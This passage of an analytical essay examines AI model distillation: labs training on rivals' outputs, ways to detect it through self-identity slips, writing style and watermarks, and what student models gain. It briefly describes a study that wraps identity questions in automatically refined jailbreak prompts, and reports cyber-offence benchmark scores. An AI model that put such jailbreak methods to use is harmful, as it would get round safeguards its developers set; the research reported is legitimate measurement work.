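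Musk's claim that all AI companies do this deserves less weight, because it made his own company's conduct look normal. In *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles*, Ostrovsky (2026) reports for TIME that there is no indication that other Western frontier labs do the same. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told TIME it would be "pretty surprising" if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind did. But according to TechCrunch's report on the testimony, *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*, tech workers had widely assumed that American labs distil each other's models to avoid falling behind. Both views are impressions, offered without evidence about a particular model. Wildeford's has some logic, since the leading lab has less to learn from its rivals than a lab several months behind.

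### Learning from an open model

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active for each token, and the company pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The company says in its announcement that it then ran an initial round of supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5", which is a Moonshot model.

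The company describes this as a bootstrap that took a small fraction of the compute. Most of the compute for this later training went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Each doubling of the amount of training added about the same number of points to Inkling's reasoning scores.

Training on the cold-start data took a small share of the compute, but the data may still have contributed a lot. Without it, Inkling might have learned much less from the 30 million attempts, or it might have reached the same level somewhat later. The announcement gives no result for a run without the cold-start data, so nobody outside the company can tell.

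The scores suggest that Inkling is more than a copy of Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares the two models on 19 tests of capability, and Inkling is ahead on 16. Some of the margins are tiny, such as 29.7% against 29.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Others are large, such as 63.8% against 51.3% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The comparison is rough, because Kimi K2.5 was not Inkling's only teacher and the company ran the tests itself or took the scores from elsewhere. Still, a model that had mostly copied Kimi K2.5 would not be expected to beat it by 12 points on Terminal-Bench.

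Thinking Machines Lab disclosed Kimi's involvement in its announcement, but not in the model card, which describes part of the data as "synthetically generated or augmented" and names no teacher. The company's *Training Data Documentation*, a general statement about all its models, doesn't name one either. A lab that preferred not to disclose its teacher could publish the same two documents, so the lack of a named teacher in a lab's documentation is poor evidence that it had none.

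Academic developers also train on rivals' outputs, and do so more openly. Olmo 3, for instance, was trained on outputs from both open and closed models, including reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1. Ettinger and colleagues report that its final 32-billion-parameter version scored 78.1 on AIME 2025, a maths competition, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored 56.3. Olmo 3's developer also used other models' outputs and its own reinforcement learning, so access to R1 explains only part of Olmo 3's performance.

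In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital uses Inkling to point out that an American lab may legally learn from a Chinese open model but not from GPT or Claude. It suggests a chain in which Chinese labs allegedly extract abilities from closed American models and release open weights, which American companies then learn from. This is plausible, since Anthropic has attributed millions of exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and some of what Inkling learned from Kimi K2.5 could have come from those exchanges. But nobody has shown that K2.5 trained on them, or traced a particular ability from Claude through Kimi to Inkling. A similar chain may run in the other direction. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Grok is among the models American agencies say Chinese companies distilled, and Grok had itself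 learned from OpenAI's models.

If such chains matter, counting only a lab's direct exchanges with a frontier model understates how much the lab depends on that model. Some American developers of open models would also depend on closed frontier models through an intermediate model.

### Starting from someone else's weights

Cursor went further than Thinking Machines. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a model for writing software, without saying that it had started from Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users found references to Kimi and that Cursor then confirmed the model's origin. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi under an "authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, which hosts open models. Kimi's licence has few conditions. According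 to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit Kimi.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor built its model on Kimi K2.5. Cursor chose Kimi after comparing candidate base models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, how much they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. It then continued next-token training on a large, mostly code dataset, added a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and finished with reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Cursor had first tested the approach at a smaller scale on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and found that the better the model had become at predicting code, the higher it scored after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

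Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi. Cursor's reinforcement learning also seems to have added real ability, because it raised both the model's average score and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If it had only taught the model to pick more reliably among solutions it could already find, only the average score would have risen.

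Robinson's figure implies that Cursor used roughly three times as much compute as went into the base model, so it probably had enough to pretrain a model like Kimi K2.5 itself. It may have lacked the data, staff or time, and the figure presumably leaves out Moonshot's failed experiments. Still, Cursor took the weights because they were good and available, not because it had no other way to get a base model.

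Even Meta, which has far more money than Cursor, seems to have used rivals' models to train its own. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) described a new Meta model, code-named Avocado, citing unnamed insiders. According to The Decoder's summary of that reporting, Meta was training Avocado with the help of Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. The summary doesn't specify whether Meta trained on their outputs or used them in some other way.

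Smaller companies rely on Chinese weights much more. Sequoia cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The firm warns that if China stopped releasing its strongest models, products built on the existing ones would keep working but fall behind. This dispute raises the same worry about Chinese labs' reliance on closed American models.

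### What follows for the Chinese labs

Meta could pay for almost any training run it wanted, and SpaceX reportedly valued xAI at around $250 billion when it bought the company. If firms like these use other labs' models, finding that DeepSeek or Alibaba does so is weak evidence that they need to. Because a teacher model's outputs are cheap, a lab that could develop the same skills alone would often still choose to use them.

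The American cases don't show whether followers distil because they have to or because it is convenient, since none of these companies has published what its model would have been like without distillation. A follower that did without it would provide better evidence, and Microsoft says it has trained a model without another model's reasoning traces. Even if a rich American company can do without distillation, a Chinese lab with fewer chips may still need it.

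This handful of cases also doesn't show how common the practice is. They came to light through a lawsuit, a voluntary disclosure, some observant users and anonymous sources. A company that distilled a closed rival and was never cross-examined about it would not be on the list. Only the xAI case closely resembles what Chinese labs are accused of. Inkling and Composer 2 are little help in judging those accusations, because both used an open model with permission.

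xAI is also interesting because it had plenty of computing. In May 2026 it let Anthropic take over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre it had already left for a newer one. Yet Ostrovsky, using data from the research institute Epoch AI, puts Grok about five months behind OpenAI's latest model, and he gives a lag of about eight months for Chinese companies. So a follower that had both a teacher and chips to spare was still well behind.

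This suggests that compute was not xAI's main constraint that spring, though a shortage of staff may have been. Techlusive's *Elon Musk reveals xAI relied on OpenAI models “partly” to train Grok* (2026) reports that Musk described xAI in court as a smaller company with a limited team, and ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of it. More than 50 employees had also left for competitors after SpaceX bought xAI in February.

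However, Musk did not say when the distillation took place, and it may go back to xAI's first years, when it had much less hardware. The spare capacity may also have more to do with customers than with training. Downloads of Grok had fallen by 60% since January, and a company with fewer users needs fewer chips to answer them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI read the deal with Anthropic as a sign of weak demand, though he also thought xAI didn't quite know what to do with its data centres.

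A lack of compute may still be holding back the Chinese labs. xAI had chips and, by Musk's account, too few people, so training on a rival's outputs would mainly have saved it research effort. A lab with strong researchers and too few chips could use such outputs to save computing. More chips might well help that lab more than a better model to learn from, and xAI's experience would be a poor guide to what it could do.

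## Can a model's own behaviour show whose outputs it was trained on?

Anthropic and OpenAI can check their own records to see who queried their models. Outsiders have only the finished model, but they can study its answers. They can look for cases where it calls itself by the wrong name, for a style that resembles one particular model's, or for a statistical mark that another model's developer hid in that model's outputs.

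### Models that give the wrong name

A language model has no built-in knowledge of who made it, so when someone asks, it gives a name that its training text made likely. Developers usually teach it the right name during fine-tuning. But if a lab fine-tunes a model on many of Claude's replies and some of them contain "I'm Claude", the model may learn to say this too. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks this is why Chinese models say they are Claude.

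Models often misidentify themselves, and distillation is an unlikely cause in some cases. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found the problem in 7 of 27 models. They also cite a report that Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, said it was Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Google probably hadn't trained Gemini on Wenxin's answers, and Chinese web pages about Wenxin are a more plausible source of the error.

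Li and colleagues attribute the models' mistakes about their own identity to hallucination, because their answers differed statistically from those of the models they claimed to be. This is good evidence that no company was reselling another's model under a new name, but much weaker evidence against distillation, since a model trained on some of Claude's replies could still write quite differently from Claude.

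In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored models on such slips. They wrote questions such as "Which team or company developed you?" in several languages. A program called GPTFuzz embedded these in jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its instructions) and kept refining the ones that worked. GPT-4o mini then compared each reply with the facts about the model's real maker. The loose score counts any contradiction. The strict score counts only replies in which the model claims to be another known model, and the hard score counts only those strict cases where the prompt contained no identity-related keywords.

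The test covered eight models. GLM-4-Plus (from Z.ai), Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious replies most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. The other three were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Microsoft's Phi-4. DeepSeek-V3 had a strict score of 0.25 but a hard score of only 0.07, which suggests that the prompts themselves led it to give many of the wrong names. Among the Qwen-Max replies counted in the strict score, 32% referred to Claude, whereas Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT.

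Lee and colleagues treat a higher score as a sign of more distillation, but two of their own results count against this. The base version of Qwen 2.5 72B had a strict score of 0.211, and the fine-tuned version scored 0.000. The fine-tuned model is the base model with further training, so it was trained on every rival output that the base model was. Fine-tuning taught it to give the right name but did not undo the earlier training.

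Lee and colleagues describe Phi-4 as explicitly designed for GPT distillation, yet it didn't get the highest score, because it mostly said that Microsoft had made it, alone or with OpenAI. They infer that Microsoft had curated the model's identity data. A careful lab can therefore distil heavily and still show few signs of it on this test, so Doubao's clean result is weak evidence that ByteDance didn't distil.

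Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their jailbreaks steer the model strongly or ask it to play a role, which alone can make it give a wrong name. The automatic judge was a smaller problem, since their hand checks of samples from four of the models found it correct on about 96–100% of the replies it counted under the strict score.

### How far should "I am Claude" move a reader?

The main rival explanation is that labs collect AI-written text when they gather web pages for pretraining. The web now contains a great deal of such text, so a lab can train on it even if it has no account with Anthropic or OpenAI. The Chinese company iFlytek gave this explanation after its Spark model directed a user to an OpenAI developer page. Lee and colleagues found many outputs from the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B that identified the model as GPT, and pointed to web data as a likely source. DeepSeek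 conceded that the web pages used to pretrain V3 also contained AI-written text.

*STEMMA* (2026), another study of how models misstate their identity, found that most wrong claims named companies like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Distillation would explain this, but so would the fact that people write about these companies more than most others.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the web matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab fine-tuned its model on replies it had collected from Claude. Suppose also that 40% of models trained this way would call themselves Claude during a test, and that 10% of other models would do so because of web text. Out of 100 labs, 20 used Claude's replies, and 8 of their models give the name. The other 80 didn't, and 8 of their models give it too. So only half of the models that say "I am Claude" come from labs that distilled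 it. In odds:

odds after the reply = (0.20 / 0.80) × (0.40 / 0.10) = 1, or 50%

The answer changes a lot with the false-positive rate, which is the share of models that give Claude's name without that training:

| False-positive rate | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 98% |
| 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 29% | 62% |

Nobody seems to know how often models claim to be Claude without having trained on its replies. Measuring this would take a set of models that had trained on the recent web but were known not to have trained on replies collected from Claude. The 26% that Li and colleagues found covers every kind of wrong identity, and some of those models may have distilled. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests a much lower rate for reasoning models from leading American labs, which were confused about their identity in 4 of 320 trials.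 In one of these, OpenAI's o4-mini said it was Claude Instant. But these labs may be unusually good at teaching their models the right name, so the rate for followers could be higher.

Asking the same model a hundred times doesn't help much, because a model that learned the name from the web will also repeat it. If a model never gives the name, that is only weak evidence against distillation. With the 40% and 10% above, it would lower a 50% suspicion only to 40%.

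Another possibility is that the reply came from Claude itself. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found a hosting company serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. If a model's weights are public, a tester can avoid this problem by downloading them and running the model directly.

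### Whose answers does it resemble?

A lab can correct the name a model gives itself with a small amount of training data, but the model's style affects everything it writes. Lee and colleagues therefore also measured how closely models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, using three public sets of prompts covering general reasoning, maths and instruction-following. Another model graded each pair of answers from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar) on style, logic and content.

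| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o (August 2024 version) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.24 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.05 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 |
| Doubao | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 |

The three models with the most suspicious identity replies also score high here. As a check, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data. Its score on one prompt set rose from 3.55 after the first pass through the data to 4.22 after the third. Training on a teacher's answers seems to raise the score, at least on prompts the student has already seen.

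Two good solutions to a maths problem will look alike whoever wrote them. When Lee and colleagues compared models' answers to maths prompts with those of OpenAI's o1-preview, DeepSeek's R1 scored 4.68 for similarity, higher than OpenAI's own o1 at 4.50. The small models that DeepSeek openly fine-tuned on R1's outputs scored only 3.2 to 3.8 when compared with R1. If the score measured distillation, R1 would be more of a copy of o1-preview than these models are of R1. The score probably largely reflects ability and formatting.

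Stories and opinion pieces make a better test, because they have no single right answer. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models write stories, news articles and op-eds, and asked frontier models to name the author of each text. The three best detectors (Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) named the right lab for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax M3 to GPT.

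A detector might answer "Claude" only because it has never seen the new model and defaults to a familiar name. Desai and colleagues checked for this by reading the detectors' stated reasons. Two of the three had also attributed most of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude, but they cited few of Claude's habits as reasons. They cited many more for K3's texts, including a dry wit that all three mentioned. Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of K2.6's. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift.

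Kimi K3 does seem to write more like Claude than its predecessors did. Ordinary web text is a poor explanation for such a quick change between versions, unless Moonshot changed which pages it trained on. The change in style is better evidence of distillation than a model giving the wrong name for itself, and it fits Anthropic's account of Moonshot's activity. But Kimi K3 could also have picked up the style from another lab's model that had trained on Claude's outputs.

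The style results don't match the counts of exchanges. Anthropic's largest count by far is for Alibaba, yet Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max reads like GPT. GLM-5.3 reads like Claude, although Anthropic's September report attributes far fewer exchanges to its maker, Z.ai. The detectors may still be right about Qwen, since American agencies say Alibaba distilled GPT-5 as well. And if a lab used Claude mainly for code or maths, its model's op-eds might show little trace of Claude.

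*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATLAS, a tool for identifying whose outputs a model was trained on. ATLAS adapts a language model separately to the text of each model family, such as GPT or Claude, then checks which adapted version gives a new text the highest probability. It found the right teacher for every tested student model whose teacher was publicly known. In its main task, identifying which of five families wrote a text, it was right 99.7% of the time on familiar kinds of text and model versions, but only 74.3% when both were new. ATLAS always picks the best match among the families it has learned, so it will return a teacher even for a model that never had one.

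Parikh asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound", and 40 answers were enough to identify the exact model 92.5% of the time. Palmyra X5, from the American company Writer, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. Parikh notes that this similarity does not prove that one derives from the other.

### Marks hidden in the teacher's text

A provider can get firmer evidence by marking its outputs in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) builds on an older watermark. Before the teacher picks each token, that watermark uses a secret key and the two preceding tokens to select a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list. It then raises the scores of all green tokens by the same amount, so the teacher picks them more often than chance. A student trained on this text learns a weaker form of the same preference.

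The trouble is that the watermark promotes absurd green tokens as strongly as sensible ones. Xu and colleagues instead use a small stand-in for the unknown student, called the proxy, and change each token's score in proportion to

q × (G − L)

where q is the proxy's probability for the token, G is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and L is the total probability of all green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives 60% to green token A, 30% to B, which isn't green, and 10% to green token C. L is then 0.7, and the three changes are +0.18, −0.21 and +0.03. A green token that makes no sense in the sentence has a probability near zero, so its score barely changes.

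To test a suspected student, the owner gives it n unfinished texts and measures g, the share of next tokens that are green. A student that never saw marked text should average 50%, and its chance of reaching g or more is at most exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²). With 10,000 texts, that upper limit is 0.14 for a share of 51%, which proves little, but 0.0003 for 52%, which would be very hard to explain by luck.

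Xu and colleagues had a model with 7 billion parameters solve 7,473 school maths problems and fine-tuned students with 3 billion parameters on the solutions. In the most realistic setting, the student was of a different type from the proxy, and the owner could not see the student's probabilities or training data. The method caught 55 of 100 marked students and flagged none of 100 unmarked ones. The older watermark caught 24%. These figures use the cut-off that happened to give no false alarms in those trials, so a new batch of unmarked students might well produce a few.

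With a mark that strong, the teacher solved 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% under a much weaker mark. Few companies would accept that loss for all their customers. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only their answers to requests that look like distillation, but detection then gets harder as the share of marked text in the student's data falls. The researchers also tested students straight after fine-tuning, whereas a lab would normally go on to reinforcement learning, which may weaken the mark.

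Even a clear positive result from a watermark test shows only that the student model was trained on watermarked text. If customers had posted that text online, a lab could have collected it while scraping the web. A provider could reduce this doubt about the source by using a separate watermark key for each suspicious account, which would link the student to replies that one customer received.

### Resemblance and benefit

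Behavioural tests can sometimes support a claim that a model was trained on another model's outputs, especially when its style changes abruptly between versions or the other model's provider has planted a mark in those outputs. The tests can hardly measure how much the outputs helped, because that can vary separately from how easy they are to detect. In some of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a stronger mark made models trained on the outputs much easier to identify, while their maths accuracy barely changed.

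A teacher model can also help a student a good deal while leaving little trace. A lab might use a few thousand of the teacher's solutions as cold-start data and then train mostly on the student's own attempts, or use the teacher only to grade those attempts. Conversely, a student can pick up a teacher's style without gaining much ability. Lambert accepts that Chinese models call themselves Claude because of distillation, but argues that distillation matters less and less to their performance.

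## What does a student model gain from a teacher's outputs, and what does it not gain?

None of the accused labs has published a comparison of a flagship model trained with and without a teacher's outputs, but researchers have made many such comparisons on smaller models since 2023. A student seems to gain a lot when the outputs help it use skills it has already partly learned, and much less when it lacks the knowledge the task requires.

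### Copying ChatGPT's style

In an early test, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. They took almost 90,000 examples from a conversation-sharing website, chat servers and an existing research dataset, so they didn't need to query ChatGPT for them.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the students' replies at least as good as ChatGPT's.

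The students did much worse on standard tests of academic knowledge, Wikipedia facts and short programming problems. Training on ChatGPT's replies left their scores flat or lowered them. Adding more replies, up to 150 million tokens, didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

The raters had mostly been judging style. When the researchers asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE (both are reinforcement learning methods), ChatGPT gave a mostly correct answer with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The best student's answer had the same structure and confident tone but was completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject could easily prefer it. Gudibande and colleagues argue that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and that a student can't close this gap by training on a thousandth as much text as it was pretrained on.

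Narrow imitation worked much better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, the Wikipedia test, and a student trained only on these came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. So even in 2023 a student could gain real ability from a teacher's outputs, as long as the data covered the task closely. This is relevant to the present dispute because the accusers mostly describe campaigns aimed at particular skills, such as coding.

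### What the working adds to the answer

The 2023 students learned mainly from finished replies, without reasoning traces.

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes a reasoning trace for a problem that asks how far a man drives in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. A student that sees only the question and the answer, 999,000, must learn to produce that number in one step. The trace breaks the problem into smaller steps. A year has three four-month periods, 37,000 × 3 is 111,000, and 111,000 × 9 is 999,000. Each step is a calculation that even a small model can often do.

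They tested how much this helps on the base version (before Meta's fine-tuning) of Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it either on questions and final answers or on traces that summarized the working of one of three commercial models. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH contains harder competition problems, and each score is an average over three runs.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
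|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's traces | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's traces | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On GSM8K, training on the traces raised the student's score by about 50 points more than training on the answers alone. Much of that gain may come from the student writing out sums it could already do, rather than from learning arithmetic from Claude or GPT. A base model often fails to answer in the expected form, so its score of 0.76% probably understates what it could do. Training on final answers fixes the form, but it also teaches the model to skip the working.

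The teacher didn't need to be a frontier model either. In another experiment in the same paper, the student trained on full traces from an open model with 7 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The student scored 58% on GSM8K, slightly higher than when it trained on summaries from any of the commercial models. The runs weren't identical, so the scores can't be used to rank the teachers, but they suggest that for school maths, training on full traces matters at least as much as which model produced them.

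On MATH, by contrast, the traces added only 1 to 5 points beyond what the answers gave. Allouah and colleagues don't test why, but the most likely reason is that the student couldn't do the individual steps. A GSM8K solution is a short chain of easy sums, and a model that can already do each sum mainly needs to learn to write them down. A MATH solution may need a factorisation or a fact about circles at every step. A few thousand examples can show the student where such a step belongs without teaching it how to do it. The summaries may have made this worse by leaving out intermediate steps, which matter more in hard problems.

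The student's size alone doesn't explain the low MATH scores. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) used the version of Llama-3.2-3B that Meta had already fine-tuned. After further training on solutions to 7,500 MATH problems, it scored between 47% and 53% on the MATH test and between 71% and 79% on GSM8K. It has the same number of parameters as Allouah and colleagues' student but had been through much more training before it was trained on any traces. The gap between the two students' scores is too large to ignore, but I wouldn't rely on its exact size because the two teams used different teachers and settings.

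### How little data can help

If traces mainly bring out skills that a model already has, a small number of them should be enough. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* that fewer than 920 examples noticeably improved a base model's reasoning. The distilled model also did better than models trained from the base with reinforcement learning and no example solutions.

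So few examples can't contain much mathematics. Training on them instead changed how the model approached problems. It used logical connectives and human-sounding phrases much more often, tried more approaches and commented more on its own progress. Li, Yue and colleagues saw something similar when they compared students before and after training on long traces. The tokens whose ranking changed most were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

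In 2023, copying a teacher's style was a sign that the student model had learned little else. But in a reasoning trace, some of the style is useful. A model that has just written "wait" is more likely to check the previous line, and may catch an error. This only works if the model knows enough to recognise the error.

### Larger students gain more

In the best-known demonstration of learning from traces, DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the fine-tuned models with R1 on AIME, MATH and GPQA (graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry).

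| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. The largest student, with a twentieth of R1's total parameters, scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 on AIME, and the smallest scored about a third as high.

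Some tests show this loss much more clearly than others. On MATH, even the smallest student scored fairly close to R1. On GPQA, it scored only 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many GPQA questions require scientific facts as well as reasoning, and a small model has less room to store those facts. A reader who saw only the MATH scores would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability the student had gained.

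These figures show how close the students came to R1, but not how much they gained, because the table doesn't include their scores before distillation. They may also overstate the students' ability. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, so that they do worse elsewhere. When Olmo 3's developers tested the 32-billion-parameter student on the 2025 AIME, it scored 56.3. The 2025 problems may have been harder, but a drop of that size is a reason not to rely on one year's competition.

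Li, Yue and colleagues compared students more directly. They fine-tuned ten models on short or long solutions to the same 7,500 problems, keeping only solutions that passed a check, and averaged each student's scores on five maths tests. The results for the six Qwen2.5 students were:

| Student's parameters | After short traces | After long traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 |
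| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and larger students did better with long ones. The four Llama students showed the same pattern. A very small student could also do worse with a stronger teacher. The 0.5-billion-parameter student averaged 20.4 with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 16.9 with a 72-billion-parameter one. The 32-billion-parameter student averaged 53.0 with the smaller teacher and 59.5 with the larger.

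The long and short traces came from different models, so length isn't the only difference between them. More data might also have helped the small students. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, far more text than solutions to 7,500 problems. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short ones, which was better than with either kind alone.

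The accused labs train much larger students than the ones in these experiments. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so the problem that held back the smallest students is unlikely to affect them. If the trend continues at that scale, such models could make better use of a frontier model's long traces than any of the students tested. But a large base model already trained on a lot of maths and code may have less to gain. No published experiment shows which effect is larger.

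### Why imitation may fail on long tasks

A maths trace covers one problem, but fixing a large program or breaking into a network can take hundreds of actions, each of which depends on the results of the previous ones. If a student has trained only on runs that went well, its first mistake puts it in a situation that none of its examples covered, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers who train robots by imitation call this compounding error.

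A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a teacher and its student each make a mistake on 1% of steps. The teacher repairs nine mistakes out of ten, so it fails for good on only 0.1% of steps. The student has never seen a repair, so every mistake ruins the task. If p is the chance of an unrepaired mistake at each step and T is the number of steps, then

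chance of finishing = (1 − p)^T

| Steps in the task | Student (p = 1%) | Teacher (p = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

The student looks almost as good as its teacher on ten-step tasks, but it almost never finishes 500-step tasks, which the teacher usually completes. The two make mistakes equally often, so the whole difference comes from the teacher being better at correcting them.

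The number of wasted steps also grows faster than the length of the task, because a longer task gives the student more chances to go wrong and leaves more steps to spoil afterwards. If the student has a probability p of going wrong at each of T steps and never recovers, it can expect to spend about pT²/2 steps off course while pT is small. With p at 1%, that is about half a step in a ten-step task. In a hundred-step task, pT is no longer small, and an exact calculation gives 37 steps. A student that recovered immediately would lose only 0.1 steps in the shorter task and 1 step in the longer one.

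Real tasks are more forgiving than this. Many mistakes do no lasting harm, and when a program crashes, it often prints the reason. Reasoning traces also contain false starts and corrections, so a student trained on them gets some examples of fixing mistakes. But those mistakes are the teacher's, which may differ from the student's, and a summarised trace may leave out the corrections.

A follower can also have the teacher grade or correct the student's attempts, so that the training data includes the student's own mistakes. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude as a grader could serve this purpose.

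The most important reply is that labs also use reinforcement learning, which trains the student on its own attempts. When an attempt goes off course but still succeeds, the student learns from the recovery. Epoch AI, drawing on Lambert, argues that a model that reasons well across many kinds of task typically needs a large amount of this training, so distillation is unlikely to account for all of its ability.

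But reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. A batch of eight attempts by the student above would contain at least one success only about 5% of the time on a 500-step task, compared with 97% on a 100-step task. The lab could therefore begin with shorter tasks. If this training cut the student's unrepaired mistakes from 1% to 0.3% of steps, the student would finish 22% of the 500-step tasks and 87% of batches would contain a success, so the lab could then train on the longer tasks.

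So compounding error is a strong argument against a follower that only imitates, but a weak one against a follower that imitates first and then does a lot of reinforcement learning, as the main Chinese labs do. For such a follower, the teacher's outputs may matter most as cold-start data, though the lab may be able to do without them.

### Kimi K3 beyond the headline benchmarks

The White House said in April that distilled models only appear to match the originals on select benchmarks. If so, they should do worse than the originals on unusual or demanding tests, and Kimi K3 seemed at first to do so.

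*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that K3 scored 57 at release on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. K3 also came second to Fable 5 on a test of long business projects that end in spreadsheets, presentations and memos, which suggests that it can handle at least some tasks with many steps.

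Kimi K3's hacking ability was much weaker. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it jointly and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. ExploitBench, one of their two tests, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It measures how far a model progresses, from triggering the faulty code to running code of its own choice. The other test simulates a corporate network with a 32-step route to the target that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete.

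| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks where the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

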